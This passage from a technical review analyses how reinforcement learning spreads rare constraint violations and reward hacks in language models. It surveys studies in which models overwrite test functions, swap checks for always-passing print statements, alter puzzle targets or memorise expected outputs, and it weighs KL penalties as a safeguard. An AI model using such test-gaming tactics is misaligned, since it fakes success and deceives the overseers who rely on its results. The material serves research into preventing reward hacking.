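| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

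The wait for "midnight" was 1.6 times as long as the wait for "forgotten". The replicator form predicts 1.7 times, and the slower form predicts more than four. Among the rarer words, the wait for "ocean" was 2.4 times as long as for "midnight", which is between the replicator form's prediction of 1.3 and the slower form's prediction of about three. The company gives only one figure per word, so small differences mean little.

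Treating all violations as one quantity is a simplification, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) offers some theoretical support for it. The paper groups rollouts into strategies and argues that, under GRPO and DAPO, probability shifts faster between strategies than among the rollouts within one. A strategy that gains a relative advantage then takes probability from the others.

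### The race with compliant skill

The gap does not stay constant, because training also raises $s_c$. Suppose the gap starts at $D$ and shrinks as $De^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps it takes to fall to 37% of its starting size. Adding up the growth over the whole run shows that the log-odds of a violation can rise by at most $\kappa D\tau$. Starting from a probability $p_0$, violations reach half of all rollouts only if

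$$\kappa D\tau>\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

With $\kappa=0.1$ and $D=0.8$ as before, the violation probability ends up here:

| Starting probability | Fast improvement in honest work ($\tau=50$) | Slow improvement ($\tau=100$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 75% |
| 1% | 36% | 97% |

An agent that violates the constraint in one rollout per thousand can end up mostly compliant or mostly violating, depending on how quickly it learns to fix bugs. If $s_c$ eventually rises above $s_v$, violations become rarer again. If $s_c$ levels off below $s_v$, the violation keeps spreading, as in Geodesic's simulation, where faithful work earns 0.8 and a hack earns 1.0.

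The formula leaves out an important effect of violations on $s_c$. An agent learns to fix bugs within the rules mainly from rollouts in which it does so. As violations spread, those rollouts become scarcer, so $s_c$ rises more slowly and may even fall. Once a violation is common enough, this makes fixes within the rules less able to compete with it.

Prime Intellect saw the competition directly when it varied the difficulty of the ordinary task. The prompts asked for short texts that followed rules on things like sentence length and word choice. The training score combined a visible reward for following the rules with a hidden one for using the word "silver". When the visible reward required passing every check, which the model could hardly ever do, "silver" reached half of the responses after 38 steps. It took 58 steps when the visible reward was the average over all the checks, and 77 steps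 when it was the average over seven of them, where the model could steadily improve.

When the visible task was so easy that the model scored full marks from the start, "silver" took 47 to 51 steps. The model could still increase its reward because "silver" earned a bonus on top of the visible reward, whereas violating an unrewarded constraint earns no such bonus.

The company also added a rule against any word containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. This made the hack spread faster, apparently because the visible reward became harder to improve.

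### Learning to overwrite the tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a setting closer to the running example. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt names `run_tests()` as the function that will evaluate the solution, but doesn't include its code. If the model defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one. A solution earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, so one with a fake test function that accepts anything earns as much as a correct answer.

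Each GRPO step uses 256 attempts, 16 at each of 16 problems. In an earlier version of the environment, the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts before training, a rate of about one every four steps. The model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it relied on its own tests to pass in about 79% of attempts at held-out problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never did either, so the habit came from the reward, not from practice at programming.

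The 2026 version includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which did not stop the model from learning the hack. On a set of easier problems, the model learned to hack in 60% of runs, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking emerged about 70 steps later on average. The race predicts both effects, since a model that can already solve more problems gains less by overwriting the tests.

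### SimHack: 325 runs of the same race

Deng and colleagues used nearly the same loophole to find out how much the training recipe (the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate) matters. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters under 33 recipes. In 305 of the 325 runs, the model could overwrite `run_tests()`. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the most minimal code possible. Passing those examples earned full reward, so a model could succeed by memorizing the expected outputs. Deng and colleagues defined the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked.

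The race helps explain why a higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. The formula uses only the logarithm of the starting probability, while the speed of learning and the gap in success rates scale the whole result. The definition of hacking also includes some attempts that earn no reward, and training does not reinforce a hack that fails, however often the model tries it.

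This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's results, where a word's starting frequency predicted fairly well how fast it spread. But the forest stories had no extra rules for the model to learn, so the rewarded word had little competition. Starting frequency probably predicts the onset well when little else is changing, and poorly when honest skill is improving at the same time.

Chance also affects when onset occurs. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and repeatedly split each recipe's runs into halves. The median onsets of the two halves differed by an average of 23.5%.

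A higher learning rate, like larger groups, could bring the onset forward. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ instead of the usual $7\times10^{-5}$, the predicted and actual onsets matched perfectly, probably because none of those runs reached the onset and Deng and colleagues assigned such runs the last step of training as their onset. In the simple model, a lower learning rate slows the violation and the honest improvement equally, so $\kappa D\tau$ stays the same. The outcome is delayed but doesn't change, though a short run may end before the hack takes over.

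Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later in training, when few correct solutions remain to compete with the hacks. An easier problem set also helps, which is compatible with this explanation because such a set keeps correct solutions common throughout training.

Their simulator, SimHack, predicts such effects without training a language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. At each step, it samples a group of outcomes from these probabilities, calculates advantages as GRPO does and updates the probabilities. An outcome on one problem can also change the probabilities on others, by amounts estimated from real runs.

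Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the larger one. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. Without the recipe that the models apparently never hacked under, the errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%, and SimHack is still more accurate.

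They then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. This is good evidence that the training recipe can affect how much a model improves before it starts hacking, at least within a run of fixed length. But SimHack needs example runs in which someone has already identified the hack, so it can't predict a violation nobody has thought of. The tests also used the same model family and the same pool of problems.

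The simulator also identified which problems hacking spread from most readily. In the minimal-code runs, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were common at first and clear memorization was much rarer, but memorization took over. On the problem that most influenced others, one rollout returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid, stored answers for two smaller grids, and 0 for everything else.

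### Shortcuts that already accompany success

A violation can also spread because it tends to occur in rollouts that succeed for other reasons. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions, using a language model as the judge. The judge scored how well each answer met the task's criteria, and a second judge added 0.5 to the score if the answer contained a chosen shortcut, such as self-praise.

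For the first 60 steps, before hacking took hold, they measured how the shortcut related to success at the real task. Their odds ratio divides the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut is more common in successful answers.

| Task | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
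| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. The covariance between reward and behaviour suggests why. Both the ordinary reward and the bonus reinforce a shortcut that accompanies success, whereas self-praise had to overcome an ordinary reward that favoured answers without it.

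There were only six runs, and Wang and colleagues did not hold the shortcuts' starting frequencies equal. The ratio also pools answers to different prompts, so it partly reflects which prompts are hard. Two other combinations, blessing phrases in instruction following and a particular format in health answers, never led to hacking. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their rarity.

They also found that a shortcut spreads slowly if the model has trouble performing it. Most shortcuts became at least 40 percentage points more common in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format shortcut, which the model produced correctly only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other shortcuts. Changing the size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast shortcuts spread during this phase.

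Violating an unrewarded constraint earns no bonus, so the violation's association with success matters even more. If agents that edit the changelog also work through a bug thoroughly, training will reinforce the edits even though they contribute nothing to fixing it.

### Violations that fail at first

Some ways of violating a constraint work better than others. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the test function for LeetCode problems but never suggested that they use it. From the start, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real test cases that their own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models largely stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they started rewriting the tests again,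 this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in between taught the models what a passing output looks like. Selection among different kinds of violation could explain the pattern more simply. For example, 30% of rollouts might write real tests and succeed 2% of the time, while 0.1% write print statements and always succeed, and the rest comply and succeed 5% of the time. Violating rollouts would then succeed only 2.3% of the time overall, so training would at first lower the total violation rate. But print statements would become more common because they always succeed. An early fall in violations can therefore hide the spread of a kind that works.

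The researchers proposed that the models returned to hacking because honest work earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways. First, they gave the models easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama model still did. Second, they kept the problems fixed and limited how many correct rollouts out of 256 could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. The second test is the most direct evidence for the race between honest work and hacking, because it weakens the reinforcement of honest work without making the hack easier.

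At the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of attempts and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. Hacking had largely displaced their ability to solve problems honestly. Without write access, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models trained without the loophole.

### Traces of hacking in earlier training data

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples from a stronger model before they start reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a few bad examples can make a later violation more likely. In its task, an arithmetic game, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test or change the puzzle itself.

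Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. At first the fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but several learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. When they removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

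The examples also determined how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test to accept anything, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A Qwen2.5-3B model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle instead. For example, when it couldn't reach 57, it changed the target to 175, a number it had reached.

Three small models were fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated, to test whether the share of bad examples mattered. More cheating examples led to earlier cheating. For one Llama model, the share affected only the timing, and cheating reached about 80% in every case. For Qwen2.5-3B, it also affected the final rate, which was about 19% with 5% bad examples and about half with 10% or 20%. Cheating did not spread in some models, and in Llama-3.1-8B it stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data.

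These results agree with Lyu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on junk answers let junk take over in later training. They also show a weakness in the common practice of keeping any example that passes the test. If violating an unrewarded constraint helps a stronger model succeed, that filter will keep the violations and pass them on.

### How well hacking stands in for a broken instruction

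These experiments all concern reward hacking or rewarded shortcuts, but the same equations would describe the loop for any behaviour that earns reward more often than its alternatives. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a rare violation can take over and that honest success can slow it down, but weaker evidence about how often this happens with ordinary constraints.

Overwriting `run_tests()` earns full reward on any problem, however hard. Most violations help much less. An eleventh paid request might raise an agent's chance of success by ten percentage points. With a reward gap of 0.1, the violation in the earlier example would take 691 steps to grow from 0.1% to half of all rollouts, compared with 86 steps at a gap of 0.8. That gives the agent far more time to learn to do as well without the violation.

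An ordinary violation, however, may keep its advantage for longer. A fake test replaces the skill of fixing bugs, so a skilled agent gains little from it. But an agent may gain more from each extra search request as it gets better at using the results, so $s_v$ and $s_c$ can rise together without the gap between them closing.

Another difference is that most of these models did not break any instructions. The LeetCode prompts never forbade writing a new `run_tests()`, and the standard Countdown prompt told the model to edit the files so that the test passed. A model that has learned to follow instructions might start with far fewer violations if the prompt forbade them.

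Two of the studies did add prohibitions, with opposite results. Khalifa and colleagues told the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B not to modify the test file. Cheating stayed below 20%, but the model solved only about 40% of puzzles under a mild version of the instruction and none under a strict one. Prime Intellect told its models not to write about metals or metallic colors while rewarding them for using the word "silver". The word took over sooner, after 41 steps instead of 64 in a 1-billion-parameter model and 53 instead of 66 in a 3-billion-parameter one. The company suspects that mentioning metals made the models more likely to write about them. A prohibition can thus raise or lower the initial rate of violations, and any that still earn more reward can spread.

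Finally, the same hack works on every problem in these environments, so each success reinforces nearly the same behaviour. With real instructions, one task may forbid changes to the tests, another may limit paid requests, and a third may allow both. How far a violation spreads across such tasks depends on whether the model learns to break one particular rule or to disregard rules in general. Only training on tasks with stated limits can show which it learns.

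## The KL penalty to a reference policy

The usual safeguard against unwanted change in this kind of training is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference policy. If the reference policy rarely edits test files, the penalty discourages a coding agent from starting to edit them. How much this helps depends on the penalty's weight $\beta$ and on how often the agent can earn the reward without editing those files.

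### What the penalty measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt $x$, the penalty uses

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A trainer estimates the KL divergence from a rollout the model has just written, by adding up the log-probabilities the model gives to the rollout's tokens and subtracting the total the reference policy gives to the same tokens. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows this in a few lines of code. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible output, whereas the estimate uses rollouts that training produces anyway.

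Because the KL divergence is averaged over the model's own samples, the penalty is much larger for some changes than for others. Suppose the reference policy edits tests once in 10,000 rollouts and the trained agent does so half the time. In the half of the agent's rollouts with edits, editing is 5,000 times as likely as under the reference, which contributes $\log 5000\approx8.5$. The other half contributes $\log 0.5\approx-0.7$, and the average is 3.9. Dropping a common behaviour increases the divergence less. If the reference used two debugging methods equally often and the agent drops one, the divergence is only $\log 2\approx0.7$, since the average doesn't include rollouts that the agent no longer produces.

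The KL penalty has no term for the constraint. It discourages test editing only because the reference policy rarely edits tests. If the reference edited tests in 30% of rollouts, the penalty would penalize a drop to 0% as well as a rise to 100%.

The penalty's effect is clearest when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. Agrawal and colleagues point out that only the penalty then moves the model, pulling it toward the reference. They see a risk that the model will unlearn its progress on hard problems. An agent that had begun to violate a constraint could also recover some of the reference's compliance this way, though trainers usually compute the penalty only on training prompts.

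### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, training with the penalty tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Take the reference policy, multiply each output's probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{R(y')/\beta}.$$

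Taking logarithms gives $R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the optimal policy when rewards are 0 or 1. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each success relative to each failure by $e^{1/\beta}$, but leaves the relative probabilities of any two successes unchanged. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the reference policy with its failures filtered out. This limit is the closest policy to the reference among those that always succeed.

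### How the odds of a violation change

Let $p_v$, $s_v$ and $s_c$ be the reference policy's violation probability and success rates. Before rescaling, violating rollouts have a total weight of $p_v(1-s_v+s_v e^{1/\beta})$ at the optimum, and compliant rollouts have $(1-p_v)(1-s_c+s_c e^{1/\beta})$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{odds of violating at the optimum}=\frac{p_v}{1-p_v}\times\frac{1-s_v+s_v\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-s_c+s_c\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

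Suppose the reference edits tests once in 10,000 rollouts and always earns the reward when it does. With $\beta=0.1$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,026.

| Compliant rollouts that succeed under the reference | Multiplier on the odds of violating | Violation probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 1% |
| None | 22,026 | about 69% |

When half of the compliant attempts succeed, the successful ones get the same boost as the violation and take almost all of the probability. When none succeed, the only alternatives to the violation are failed attempts. Making a one-in-10,000 behaviour nearly certain incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\log 10{,}000\approx0.92$, slightly less than the reward of 1 that the behaviour earns.

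Lowering $\beta$ hardly changes the first two rows, because the multiplier levels off at $s_v/s_c$. In the last row, it removes the remaining restraint. With $\beta=0.001$, a weight that some recent recipes use, the same shift incurs a KL penalty of 0.009, and the violation probability is almost 100%.

A developer could instead raise $\beta$ to about 0.22, which would hold the violation in the last row at 1%. But suppose that the agent's only successes on another bug are honest fixes, which it initially finds once in 10,000 attempts. The same $\beta$ would hold those at 1% too.

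*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that any positive $\beta$ keeps the optimal policy below full success if the reference sometimes fails. With $\beta=1$, for instance, if the reference solves a problem 10% of the time, the optimal policy would solve it only 23% of the time. The paper proposes penalizing only changes in the mix of correct outputs. This penalty wouldn't limit the total success rate, and it would discourage violations from making up a larger share of successes. But it wouldn't help on prompts where all of the reference's successes are violations.

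### What a real model can't select

The main objection to the formula is that it assumes the model can choose any distribution over outputs. In the first row, the optimum multiplies the ratio of honest successes to honest failures by 22,026. To reach that optimum, the model would have to become an almost perfect bug fixer. It can't simply select its honest successes, because it can't predict which attempts will work.

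Consider the opposite extreme, in which training can change how often the agent violates the constraint but not how well either kind of attempt works. If $p$ is the new violation probability, the objective is $p\,s_v+(1-p)\,s_c$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $p$ and $p_v$. Setting its derivative to zero shows that the odds of violating rise by a factor of $e^{(s_v-s_c)/\beta}$. With the same numbers as before:

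| Compliant rollouts that succeed | Violation probability if the model can select its successes | Violation probability if it can only change how often it violates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 1% | about 1% | about 67% |
| None | about 69% | about 69% |

With $\beta=0.001$, the last column would be almost 100% in every row. A real agent is somewhere between these extremes, because it does get better at fixing bugs, but only gradually.

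Dymetman makes a related argument about networks that can't represent the ideal optimum. In one example, three answers make up 20%, 44% and 36% of the reference's successes. One candidate policy keeps almost exactly this mix and succeeds 93% of the time. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of all its outputs. The second policy scores higher on the objective above once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064. If the third answer were a violation, violations would rise from 36% of successes under the reference to 90% under the second policy. Dymetman concludes that lowering $\beta$ can push a real model toward a few successful outputs instead of the filtered reference. Whether those outputs comply would depend on which ones the network can most easily concentrate on.

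Training also seldom lasts long enough to reach the optimum, especially when the penalty is weak. In the replicator model, where $\kappa$ is the speed of learning, adding the penalty means that the log-odds of a given success against a given failure rise by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1-e^{-\kappa\beta t}\right)$$

after $t$ steps. With $\kappa=0.1$ and no penalty, they would rise by 50 in 500 steps. With $\beta=0.001$ they rise by 48.8, and with $\beta=0.04$ by 21.6. The speed is only illustrative, but runs of this length are realistic. Kojic and colleagues trained one version of Mellum 2 for 500 steps and the other for 100. In such runs, a penalty of 0.001 should barely slow a violation down, which fits the finding by Wong and colleagues that a model learned to overwrite its tests despite a penalty of that size.

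### Reward or loss

Two trainers can use the same $\beta$ and still apply very different penalties. One difference is whether the cost enters the reward or goes directly into the loss, the quantity that the optimizer reduces. Another is how they estimate the divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists several estimators, of which the most common are K1 and K3. Let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token. Then

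$$\mathrm{K1}=-\log u,\qquad \mathrm{K3}=u-1-\log u.$$

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence, but K1 can be negative for a single token. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 under the reference policy to 0.05, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is +0.31. GRPO uses K3 because it is never negative and varies less than K1, according to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

An estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations by training a Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics problems:

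| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | biased | stable |

Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty on average, even if the configuration file specifies one. Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward gave better results. With $\beta=0.05$, the Qwen model's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, which it had not trained on.

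GRPO's version of the KL penalty matters most for rare violations. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient minimises the *forward* divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, at each token, although the penalty is meant to use the *reverse* divergence. The forward divergence averages over what the reference would do, so it mainly penalises neglecting the reference's common behaviours. The reverse divergence would mainly penalise doing things that the reference would hardly ever do.

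Suppose the choice to edit a test comes down to one token, and the agent can change only how often it makes that choice. Raising the probability of an edit from 0.0001 to 0.8 gives a reverse divergence of 6.9 but a forward divergence of 1.6. If $\beta=0.1$, edits always succeed and compliant attempts succeed half the time, the optimal violation rate is 80% under the forward penalty and 1.5% under the reverse one. This calculation is idealised, and Shah and colleagues did not measure violations, but it suggests that GRPO's usual penalty is poorly suited to preventing a rare behaviour from becoming common.

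*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) changes this part of GRPO by multiplying K3 by the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it, which corrects the gradient. DeepSeek was mainly concerned about tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference. If a token's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, plain K3 pushes it back up with a weight of about 1,000 whenever the model samples it, which makes training noisy. The correction also helps when a token has become much more likely than under the reference. On a fresh sample, the corrected weight is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is about 9 for an edit that has risen from 0.0001 to 0.8, whereas plain K3 in the loss never pushes down with a weight above 1.

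### Dividing by the reward deviation

The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) writes the relative strength of the penalty as $\lambda/a$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient and $a$ is the reward scale. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect on the optimum as halving the penalty.

Original GRPO divides the reward in every group by $\sigma$ but doesn't rescale the KL penalty, which is in the loss, so a nominal $\beta$ acts like $\beta\sigma$. In a group of 16 with one success, $\sigma$ is 0.242, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like 0.024. In an evenly split group, it acts like 0.05. The penalty is therefore relatively weakest when the group's only successful response violates the constraint.

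With fractional rewards the effect can be much larger. In the earlier example, compliant rollouts pass 19 of 20 tests and violating ones pass all 20. Without the division, this gap of 0.05 would multiply the odds of violating by only $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ at $\beta=0.1$. After the division, the gap is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of violating rollouts in the group. The new gap is at least 2, however small the original gap was. The penalty would then balance the reward only after the odds had risen by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

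DeepSeek-V3.2 avoids this by leaving out the division. Another solution is to subtract the penalty from the reward before dividing, so that the division scales both by the same factor.

### Moving the reference

Trainers sometimes replace the reference with a more recent checkpoint, because a distant reference holds back learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if every round of training between these resets converges, round $i$ has the same optimum as a single round with KL weight $\beta/i$ and the original reference, because each round multiplies the probability of every output by $e^{R/\beta}$.

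For the bug with no compliant successes, the first round ends with violations in 69% of rollouts. If that checkpoint becomes the new reference, the second round ends at 99.998%. The new reference also makes the violations harder to reverse. If the developer then repairs the scoring so that compliant and violating rollouts earn the same reward, the penalty pulls the agent back toward the checkpoint's 69% rather than the original reference's 0.01%.

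Resets can still help with the task itself. In the paper's experiments with learned reward models, they worked better than a fixed $\beta$ and better than lowering the weight to $\beta/i$ with the original reference. The suggested reason is that the new reference keeps the model near the good behaviour found in the previous round, though the same effect would keep a model near bad behaviour just as well.

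Some trainers penalise divergence from the model that generated the current batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) did this with $\beta=0.04$ in GRPO experiments that started from untrained models. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when rewards were sparse. The penalty can stabilise each step, but it doesn't preserve the original model's compliance, because the reference changes along with the model.

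### Which recipes keep the penalty

Early work tried to control the amount of drift directly. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target for the divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per step to stay near it. Later recipes mostly kept $\beta$ fixed at a small value, and many recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty.

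Recipes for agents have also moved away from the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says its developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero.

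Lambert argues that the main problem in agent training is now drift between the model that generates the rollouts and the model being trained. Long rollouts may come from a slightly older version of the model, and the generation software can give tokens different probabilities than the training software does. GLM-5's developers therefore ignore any token for which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Kojic and colleagues use a similar filter. These filters keep each update close to the model that produced the data, but they can't prevent many small updates from adding up to a large change in compliance.

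Some evidence supports keeping the penalty in such systems. When Shah and colleagues trained on rollouts from older versions of the model, runs without a penalty were unstable. Adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilised them at a weight of only 0.005.

Training recipes that keep the penalty often vary its strength. DeepSeek varied it by subject and found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none. *FG-ExPO* (2026) lowers the penalty's weight on batches where the model rarely succeeds and raises it where the model often succeeds. This encourages exploration, but it also relaxes the penalty when honest attempts are failing and violating a constraint would increase reward the most.

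*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) always computes the KL penalty against the initial model, even after several rounds of training, but applies it only to tokens with an advantage of exactly zero. A response that violates a constraint and outscores the rest of its group has a positive advantage, so the penalty doesn't apply to it. The recipe also trains the model to imitate the initial model's answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round, which may preserve some habits that the task rewards don't cover.

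GLM-5's training ends with a stage meant to recover skills that were eroded by training on one goal after another. Checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. The model writes answers, and each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own. This is essentially a KL penalty with no competing reward. It could restore compliance that a later stage had eroded, if the teacher for those prompts still complied.

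### What the penalty costs in learning

The most detailed recent test of whether the penalty preserves old behaviour is *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models lose problem-solving ability while training on a fixed set of problems. The paper calls this forgetting endogenous because the model's own changes determine which problems and answers it learns from next. For example, once the model stops finding correct answers to a problem, it gets no signal from that problem to relearn them.

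The *attained gain* is the rise from a test problem's starting success rate to its best rate at any checkpoint, and the *unrecovered loss* is the drop from that best rate to the final one. When trained without a KL penalty, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had an average attained gain of 17.2 percentage points on mathematics and an average unrecovered loss of 9.6 points. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell from 63.6% to 54.0%.

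Shen and colleagues then added a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model, trying weights of 0.001 and 0.01. They compared it with replay, which stores successful answers from earlier in training and keeps training on them.

| | KL penalty compared with replay |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Both weights limited the attained gain and still left more unrecovered loss. Neither matched replay's final success rate in one attempt or in 64. |
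| Coding | The stronger weight kept most of the problems that the initial model could solve in 64 attempts, but sharply reduced the attained gain. |

They attribute the difference to what the initial model could already do. It could solve most of the coding problems at least occasionally, so staying close to it preserved those solutions. In mathematics, many successes appeared only during training, and a fixed reference can't preserve solutions it never produced.

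In the mathematics runs, training without the penalty collapsed at learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-6}$. Adding the penalty did not consistently prevent this either, whereas training with replay remained stable. The model trained with the penalty at $3\times10^{-6}$ gained less and forgot more than the model trained with replay at $6\times10^{-6}$.

Respecting a constraint is more like the coding case, because the initial model usually complies already. A KL penalty is best suited to such cases, but the weight that preserved the old behaviour in the coding case still slowed learning substantially. The comparison probably makes the penalty look more effective than it would be for constraints, because violating a constraint may earn reward, while forgetting how to solve a problem does not.

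Replay could make violations worse. It stores any answer that earns the reward, and the version Shen and colleagues used favours problems on which success is rare. If an agent succeeds on those problems only by editing the tests, replay would keep training it to do so.

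## Compliance on prompts that training never uses

A coding agent that trains only on bug fixes may later have to keep a summary under 100 words or refuse to help someone commit fraud. Its training rollouts can obey or break some constraints, such as the rule against editing test files. No training rollout obeys or breaks others, such as the word limit, so they have no $s_c$, $s_v$ or covariance to calculate. The agent's compliance with them can still change, because the same parameters produce its behaviour on every prompt.

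Let $C$ be the probability that the agent complies on some prompt that training never uses. By Bay and Yearick's formula for the update, one training group changes $C$ by about

$$\Delta C\approx\eta\,\sigma\,(\bar u_1-\bar u_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta C,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The dot product measures how much the change that favours successful bug fixes also favours compliance on the other prompt. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so unrelated habits should barely affect each other. But a model's habits are often related. Reading prompts carefully may help with both bug fixes and word limits, while a tendency to write at length may help with one and hurt the other.

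Training also gives no feedback on these prompts. If the agent starts to write overlong summaries, training neither reinforces the habit nor corrects it.

### Why training on a model's own attempts changes less

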